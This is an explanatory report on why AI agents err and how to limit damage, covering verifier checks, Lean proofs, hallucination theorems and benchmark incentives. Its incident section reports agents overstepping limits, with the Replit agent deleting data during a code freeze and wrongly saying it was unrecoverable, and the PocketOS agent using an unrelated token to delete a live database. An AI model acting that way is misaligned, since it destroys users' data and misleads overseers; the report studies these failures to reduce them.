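Suppose a perfect check costs as much as c steps and the agent checks after every k steps. There are n/k groups, each attempt at a group costs k + c, and each group takes an average of (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts. The total cost is therefore

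(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the total work is lowest if the agent checks every k ≈ √(c/ε) steps, where ε is the error rate per step and c is the work a check takes, measured in steps. If a check takes as much work as a step, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps should check about every 10 steps, and one that errs on 0.01% should check about every 100.

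Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the result of the one before. The model got 4.9% of the steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. According to the formula, it was best to check every four steps. With those checks, the model completed 99 of another 100 chains correctly, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16.

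The result of this task was unusually easy to check because a program could combine four calculations into a single formula. An airline's agent would rarely have such a shortcut. It also can't undo every cancellation, so the check has to come before the agent cancels anything.

### Why repeated checks stop helping

The law for imperfect checks assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an error. Suppose instead that the verifier always catches 450 of the airline's 500 wrong proposals and never catches the other 50, because it misreads the same insurance clause that the agent misread. Its false acceptance rate is still 10%, and the first check still leaves an error rate of 0.55%. A second check lets the same 50 errors through and rejects another 5% of the right proposals, so the error rate rises to 0.58%.

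A verifier would probably catch most errors on some checks and miss them on others, so Han gives each error its own probability of getting past the verifier. Errors with a high probability are the most likely to survive each check, so the errors that remain are, on average, harder to catch on the next one.

Han works through a case in which half of the answers are wrong at the start, the verifier accepts an average of 30% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is either 0 or 0.3:

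| Checks | Errors left, independent checks | Errors left, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A developer who measured how often the first check misses errors and assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. If the verifier is certain to accept some errors, no number of checks can bring the failure rate below the rate at which those errors occur.

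More checks can even do harm if the verifier tends to reject certain right answers, such as correct code in an unusual style. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts, on average, 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of remaining answers that are right rises from 50% before any checks to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20, because by then the checks have rejected most of the right answers.

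These figures come from formulas and simulated data, and Han has not yet measured the correlation for a real agent and verifier. But a developer can measure it simply, by collecting some of the agent's own errors and running the verifier twice on each. If the verifier accepts 30% of the errors on a single run, it would accept 9% of them both times if its verdicts were independent, and about 15% if their correlation were 0.3. The errors have to be the agent's own because a verifier may be good at catching other mistakes and still miss the ones this agent tends to make. A developer can't find the floor from two verdicts per error, however. In Han's simulations, even five verdicts barely distinguished errors that the verifier never catches from errors that it catches 3% of the time.

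If the checks' errors are highly correlated, a check that uses different evidence will catch more errors than another check of the same kind. For example, if an agent has confused two reservations, five readings of the conversation may all miss the mistake, while a single lookup in the booking database could reveal it.

### Deciding what a program can check

A program can check the airline's 24-hour rule, but not always its insurance rule. An agent at a bank or hospital may have to follow thousands of rules that outsiders wrote, so developers might want a model to decide which ones a program can check.

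Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement. Four models from three companies sorted 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Some models relied on programs too readily and others not readily enough.

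The models erred in the same direction on the rules of a credit company's agent. GPT-4o classified 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as ones a program could settle, and the other three models did so for between 29% and 62%. A newer reasoning model did worst, at 92%. This mistake is dangerous because the system then never refers the condition to a judge or a person.

One of the agent's rules forbids recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can't verify compliance by reading the record's consent field, because the agent fills in that field itself and could record consent that the customer never gave.

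The sample of agent rules has just 73 conditions, all from one credit agent, and only 24 of them need judgement, so the true percentages could easily be 15 or more points higher or lower. The four main models are also fairly old. The shift towards trusting programs too much appeared in every model, so its direction is more certain than its size.

Rhodes also tried to filter out the mistakes. Accepting only the conditions that all four models considered checkable left 41 of the 73, and seven of those were wrong. A stricter procedure had a model write each check and then tested the check, for example to make sure it used only data the agent couldn't alter. This left only 20 conditions, three of them wrong, so the share of wrong choices fell only from 17% to 15%.

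### A proof checker and an unreliable author

The clearest example of checking that works is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If a proof has a gap, the kernel rejects it, however convincing it sounds.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products of the numbers, with some of the products subtracted. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in the size of the grid, such as n⁴. Computational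 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. (The Ω stands for "at least a constant times".)

Both proofs come with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much higher standard of certainty than a mathematics journal would normally require. The models that wrote the proofs can make mistakes and may have tried many arguments that failed, but Lean's kernel accepts only a complete proof. The false acceptance rate in the law for imperfect checks is therefore practically zero, so a single check is enough.

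Without such a check, errors can reach publication. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of an independently written checker, which had a different bug. A third checker had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design and so had the same bug. Proof checkers can therefore miss the same errors as each other, though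 this happens far more rarely than it does with language models.

The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report. By October, users could recheck a proof with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof that its checking method is consistent. Another is a version of that kernel in a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

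### When the proof is right but the statement is wrong

The greater risk is that Lean checks a different statement from the one people have in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, sees this as the main issue, more than bugs in Lean. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement.

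A misstatement that is easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement replaced the exact sum with a subtraction, and in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, because 6 − 20 is 0 in Lean. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested, which is 6.

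Real projects have milder versions of this problem. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in that code. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume it. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves a corollary from the paper.

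*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. If the two arguments differ, Lean's approval is little evidence that the written one is sound, though the theorem is still true if the Lean statement is correct.

People can check a statement without reading the whole proof, which may run to millions of lines. How much work this takes depends on the definitions it uses. Everything in VP ≠ VNP can be defined in a few paragraphs. But Xena estimates that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a recently formalised theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and reports no known case of anyone carefully checking them all.

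For most agents, the hard part is getting an exact statement of what the user wants. If a customer says "cancel my flight", software can't check that the agent cancels the right one until she confirms which flight she means, ideally from details that the harness takes directly from the database. A program can then make sure that the agent cancels exactly that reservation, but it won't catch the mistake if she confirms the wrong flight.

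## Do theorems show that errors can never be eliminated?

Several papers prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false statements. The proofs depend on particular assumptions, and none gives a minimum error rate for an agent doing a specific job. An agent that lacks information it needs does have a minimum error rate, but so does a person in the same position.

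### A truth built to defeat every model

Truth is hard to define for ordinary language, so *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a simplified formal world. It contains every possible input text, in a fixed order, and a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model learns from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, its output differs from f's on at least one input. The model only has to be computable, meaning a computer can work out its output for any input in finite time.

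The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all the models of some kind, such as all those whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Count each stage of a model's training as a separate model, so that more training can't take a model off the list.
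2. List all the inputs.
3. Note the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on.
4. Define the correct output for each input as something different from the output noted for it.

Here is a small example with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
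| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Truth | No | Yes | Yes |

The correct answer differs from A's on question 1, B's on question 2 and C's on question 3, so every model makes at least one error. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. In a stronger version, the correct output for the nth input differs from the outputs of the first n models. The 1,000th model is then wrong on the 1,000th input and every later one, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

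The argument also works for a single model, because a list can have just one entry. The truth is then something other than what the model outputs. For an airline's agent, this would mean that a customer is entitled to a refund exactly when the agent decides that she isn't.

The theorem therefore proves that every model fails on at least one computable task, but it doesn't prove that the model fails at refunds, or at any other task that someone chose without looking at the model's answers. A program outside the list could perform the failed task perfectly, since f is computable.

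Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because the formal world is part of the real one. But they acknowledge that their result doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, and most of an airline agent's problems are of this kind. They also point out that their theorem about single models doesn't apply when a model learns about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database, which agents do all the time. One could repeat the diagonal argument against a model and its database together, but the truth would then have to contradict the airline's records.

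Some tasks are computable but take too long. There are 2^n sequences of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which is about a million for n = 20 and a million billion for n = 50. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with n cannot write them all out once n is large enough. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, apply this kind of reasoning to agents and argue that beyond a certain complexity language models can neither carry out a task nor verify the result. This limit applies to the model alone. An agent can often leave a long calculation to an ordinary program and the verification to a proof checker, and it can say when a task is too large for any computer.

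### Why learning to predict text leads to guessing

A statistical argument comes closer to explaining the errors people see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, will make errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof links writing an answer to judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random. A language model can take this test. If there are W possible wrong answers, we count the model as accepting an answer when its probability of writing that answer is above 1/W. Kalai and colleagues prove that

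error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/W − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Here, a calibrated model is one that gives the answers it accepts about the same total probability as the training text does.

A model judging V valid answers and W wrong ones can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer, which means its probability of writing that answer is above 1/W. That answer makes up only 1/(2W) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging. The model can also reject valid answers. If it is calibrated, the total probability it gives to all the answers it rejects must be at least what the training text gives to the valid ones among them. Each rejected answer gets at most 1/W, so the valid ones get at most V/W in total, and the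 rest goes to wrong answers.

Spelling follows patterns, so models can judge it well and rarely make spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact it has never seen. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated base model gives specific dates as often as its training text does, so it makes up dates for these people and is almost always wrong. Its error rate on birthdays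 is therefore at least about 20%. Base models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times in the training text.

The definition of a fact matters in such proofs. In an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer proof avoids this problem by starting from a division of answers into valid and wrong ones.

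Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it isn't calibrated in their sense. Agents run on models that have had further training, and can also look things up. For example, an agent can read a new customer's reservation ID in the booking database, even though the ID isn't in the training text.

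### Why further training doesn't stop the guessing

Further training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is better than an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows the score if each wrong answer cost a point:

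| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% correct and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One of these is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in software. A model that reports it couldn't find a repair scores the same as one that submits a faulty repair. Similarly, if an airline's agent is trained with a score based only on the final state of a database, it scores no higher for passing a doubtful case to staff than for cancelling the wrong trip, unless the test expects a handover.

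Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. For t = 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. Each of four models answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. The error rates below follow from the published scores:

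| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check prevented between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also left many errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Stating a penalty in the prompt wasn't enough by itself. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

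These results show that scoring by accuracy penalizes caution, but not how much of the models' guessing comes from such scoring, since the study included no models trained under different rules.

### Can a model be truthful, confident and complete at once?

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines its knowledge. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to shape the answer. It proves that if all the parts hold some relevant fact and compete to assert it, no way of combining them can have all four of these properties:

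- It reports the parts' knowledge truthfully.
- It adds no confidence beyond what the parts supply.
- It keeps every relevant part contributing.
- It gives the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how some trade talks ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about their result. Answering only "I don't know" leaves out the first fact, and an answer that invents a 15% tariff cut is false. Reporting the talks and admitting that the result is unknown is truthful, but Karpowicz notes that users may find it unsatisfying. For an airline's agent, however, this kind of answer is usually right.

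The auction is an idealisation in which each part has its own independent knowledge. Two further theorems use other assumptions. One covers parts that make different probability forecasts, and the other covers transformers, which add up scores from their parts and are the type of neural network behind most language models.

Adding scores can increase a model's confidence. Suppose two parts of the model each give odds of 3 to 1 for "refund" over "no refund", which is 75% confidence. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. That may be justified if the parts drew on separate evidence, but the model is overconfident if both relied on the same line in the booking record.

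Karpowicz says that excess confidence doesn't make an answer false. The amount of excess also depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, even though the output stays the same. When the theorems' conditions don't hold, the four properties need not conflict. The paper includes no tests on full-size models, so it can't be used to predict how often an agent will issue wrong refunds.

Its distinction between support and truth is more useful for agents. Software can sometimes check whether an answer follows from the given evidence, but a supported answer can still be false. If the booking record wrongly lists travel insurance, an agent can follow the evidence and still pay a refund the customer isn't entitled to.

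### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

An agent that fails on every message longer than 100,000 words fails on infinitely many possible messages, but if only one message in a billion is that long, these failures add only one error per billion messages. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He et al., 2025) uses this fact to answer the diagonal argument. It proves that, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even in worlds where every model makes infinitely many errors.

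Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument. That conclusion is convincing, but their proof doesn't show that a low error rate is easy to reach. The proof assumes nothing about patterns in language, so it has to cover truths with no pattern, where a model can learn an answer only by seeing it. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible messages of just 20 letters and spaces, far too many for a model to see. Real language has plenty of patterns, which is why models do well with far less data, but the proof doesn't take them into account, so we can't use it to predict a real model's error rate.

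In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) makes a simpler objection to the 2024 theorem. Real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model could in theory learn them all with enough data and computing power. In practice there are far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them has about 10^5,000,000 possible inputs.

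The objection becomes useful when developers can make the number of inputs small. The airline's cancellation policy depends on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trip has begun, so developers can check that the decision is right for all 32 combinations of answers. The agent can still misjudge, from the customer's message, whether her insurance covers her reason for cancelling.

Bowen Xu nevertheless concludes that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. A model can correct a false memory of something in its training text, but it must also generalise to new cases, and past cases never guarantee what will happen in new ones. The paper uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects to be fed every morning until the day the farmer kills it. Training a second model to detect errors doesn't solve the problem, because that model also has to generalise.

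This is a good reason not to promise zero errors in a world that can change without warning. But it gives no error rate, and it applies to the airline's human staff as much as to its agent.

Theorists have also begun to study how high the unavoidable error rate is. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers an algorithm that sees correct examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. The algorithm may keep making errors as long as their share stays below a limit. Raising the limit lets it handle more collections of languages, but for some collections an adversary can prevent it from ever producing a correct string. The unavoidable rate therefore depends heavily on which truths the theory allows. The adversarial result does not carry over directly to something like an airline's refund rules, which no adversary chooses.

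### When abstaining fails the task

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about research by Kalai and colleagues, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. Both claims can be true, because a system that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but also answers no questions.

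Bowen Xu argues that abstaining on everything a system hasn't memorised is no solution, because the system would then be just a database. Someone who tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself will expect it to work out 1 × 2.

Abstaining is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because a task may have a deadline. If a customer asks to cancel a trip two hours before departure and the agent passes her request to staff who read it the next morning, it will be too late. The agent will have failed the task without making a false statement or taking a wrong action.

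The agent may also become unsure partway through a task. If it has already canceled a customer's Thursday seat and is now unsure which Friday flight she wants, stopping leaves her with no flight. It needs to resolve such doubts before it takes a step it can't undo.

Abstentions add up over a long task just as errors do. An agent with an independent 1% chance of stopping and handing over at each step will hand over about 63% of its 100-step tasks. If it can instead ask a question and continue, it will ask an average of one question per 100-step task, which may be acceptable.

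Abstaining also works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests could barely do this. Zero wrong refunds is therefore a much easier target than zero failed requests. For example, an agent that can't issue refunds would meet the first target but fail every customer who is owed a refund.

### Is there a finite list of things to fix?

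Developers usually reduce errors by finding a kind of failure and fixing it, so it matters whether the kinds of failure ever run out. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite set of fixes can deal with every kind if an unrestricted range of tasks keeps producing failures that no earlier fix covers. The paper notes that this is a worst-case result, because the uncovered kinds could be so rare that together they hardly matter.

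They are more optimistic about a system with a fixed job, in which the tasks, tools, data, rules and users stay much the same. They assume that such a job can fail in a limited number of ways, N, and that a few of these cause most of the errors. By their formula, reducing the error rate on difficult decisions from e to a target of ε takes about N^(1 − ε/e) fixes. If N is 17, the number of kinds of failure in one large survey of model errors, five fixes would halve this error rate, 13 would cut it by 90%, and all 17 would be needed to bring it to zero.

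The last kinds of error are also the hardest to find. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. Collecting that many failures takes a very long time if the agent rarely fails.

The formula is a planning aid that rests on rough assumptions, and Arbuzov and colleagues say it has not been tested on agents' work. Agents' failures may not fit a short list, since most failures in an audit described earlier matched no type in a well-known classification. A new tool or a change in the airline's rules can also create new kinds of failure.

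Their paper provides clear counterexamples to the claim that no error can ever be eliminated. Of the 28 results they collected on targeted fixes, seven, including those on constrained output and proof checkers, bring one kind of error to exactly zero by construction. Such fixes are compatible with the diagonal argument, because a model that cannot write a malformed call can still write a well-formed call that is wrong.

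### The limit that applies to any decision-maker

Suppose many customers with two trips write "cancel my flight", and nothing else in their messages or records shows which trip they mean. If 95% of them mean the earlier trip and 5% the later one, an agent that always cancels the earlier trip will be wrong 5% of the time. No other way of guessing does better. If the agent picks the earlier trip with probability a, its error rate is

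0.05a + 0.95(1 − a)

which is lowest when a = 1. An agent that chose at random in proportion to the odds would be wrong 9.5% of the time. Voting over many such choices would bring this down to 5%, but no further.

In general, the lowest possible error rate without more information is

Σ P(x) × (1 − P(best guess | x))

where x stands for everything the agent can see and P(x) for how often that situation occurs. A better model can reach this minimum but can't go below it, and neither can an experienced member of staff with the same message and records. The hallucination theorems don't cover this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. They leave such cases out because nobody can judge the error from the question and answer alone.

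Asking the customer lowers the minimum error rate because the answer provides new information. If one request in ten is ambiguous in this way, an airline with a million requests a year will make at least 5,000 wrong cancellations by guessing. Asking about every ambiguous request takes 100,000 questions, or 20 for each error prevented. At the earlier assumed costs of $2 per question and $400 per wrong cancellation, the airline would spend $200,000 to avoid $2 million in losses. But if 1% of customers mix up their own trips when they answer, 1,000 wrong cancellations will remain.

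Agents also have to recognise when to ask, and better design can help them do so. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method called SAGE-Agent that raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, a test of such decisions. About a third of the decisions were still wrong, so much of the error on these tasks comes from the agents rather than from missing information.

To separate the two, we can ask whether a perfect reasoner who saw exactly the same text would still go wrong:

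| Situation | Could a perfect reasoner still go wrong? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a correct insurance record | No | A better model, or a tool that states whether the insurance applies |
| The agent needs a birthday that was not in its training text | Yes, if it has to guess | Looking up the date |
| A customer with two trips writes "cancel my flight" | Yes, if it has to guess | Asking her which one |
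| The booking record contains a plausible mistake | Yes | Checking another source |
| A customer wants the flight that will arrive on time | Yes | Better forecasts, though some uncertainty will remain |

In the last case, nobody can supply the missing information when the customer books. An agent can choose the flight with the best on-time record, and a storm can still delay it. The agent has broken no rule and misread no facts, so the delay is bad luck rather than a mistake.

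## What damage have agents' mistakes done, and how can it be limited?

Training, voting and checking don't catch every error, so the damage depends on what an agent can do when it makes one. Since 2025, agents have deleted several live databases. In the best-documented cases, the agent made a mistake that did serious damage because it could reach live data and nothing delayed the deletion. Sometimes the backups disappeared too. People can fix these weaknesses without a better model.

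### The Replit database, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app this way. The app's database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Lemkin told the agent in writing to change nothing without his permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the records.

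Heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" because the database looked empty. The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model explaining an earlier action can write a plausible reason that isn't the true one.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's public documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

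The first mistake did so much damage because Replit used one database for both testing and the live app, so the agent's experiments could affect real records. The freeze was also only an instruction in the conversation, and no software enforced it.

No one disputes the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's behaviour unacceptable and announced changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. But the harm was smaller than the first reports suggested. Heise reports that Lemkin described the app as a demo with real data in it and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

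### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder described the deletion of its database in a post about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. By Crane's account, events then went as follows:

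1. A login credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. The agent looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it for managing web addresses.
3. The agent used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted the volume that held the live database.
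4. Railway's system carried out the command without asking anyone to confirm it.
5. The backups in the same volume disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of bookings from the past three months. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

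In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data. Crane and Railway agree on which command the agent ran and that nobody had told it to delete anything, but they disagree about the weaknesses that made the deletion possible. Crane says every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that its website didn't make the choice clear. These narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there, so that a token for web addresses could never delete data.

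Crane thought Railway kept backups only in the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab says the company also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

### A course platform, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, blames himself for a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file.

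1. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform set-up that ran his live course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list, Terraform started to build everything again, and he stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the lists.
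4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
5. The agent announced that it would delete the resources through Terraform because this was cleaner. Grigorev thought it meant the duplicates and let it continue.

Terraform deleted the live database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

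The agent's error was to swap the state files and then delete everything on the list without checking what was on it. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only created duplicates, which Grigorev could have removed safely.

### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole edited season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

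TV4's programme director then blamed human error and a backup that hadn't worked. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that the director's comments did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

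The deletion and the failed backup are confirmed, but the claim that an agent deleted the files is an anonymous allegation that the broadcaster denies, so this case shouldn't count as an agent's mistake. It does show how much damage a failed backup can do, whoever deletes the files. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

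### Why incident lists give causes but not rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agents' failures and weaknesses. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a supporting quotation and a source that the researchers could retrieve. They set aside 52 leads that had no such source.

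| How the case came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Only the 92 failures without an attacker were unintended mistakes, and many of those involved physical machines that don't run on generative AI. In 38 of the 92, a generative AI system took the harmful or risky action itself. Recurring causes among the 92 include destructive commands, as at Replit, and agents publishing things without being told to.

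These counts don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a list has 40 incidents for one agent and ten for another. If the first agent has completed 100 million tasks and the second has completed one million, the second fails 25 times as often.

The counts also depend on who publishes reports. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 were first reported by a single security website, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with harm from 24% to 31%, even though the agents are no more dangerous.

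The registry doesn't show whether requiring human approval reduces harm. Among the same 336 records, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved harm, compared with 8% of those with agents that needed approval. But the approval group has just 25 records, and 23 of them are reported weaknesses or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. The other two both involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of cases, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for those that needed approval. Even the adjusted figures can't settle the question, because the approval group has so few real failures.

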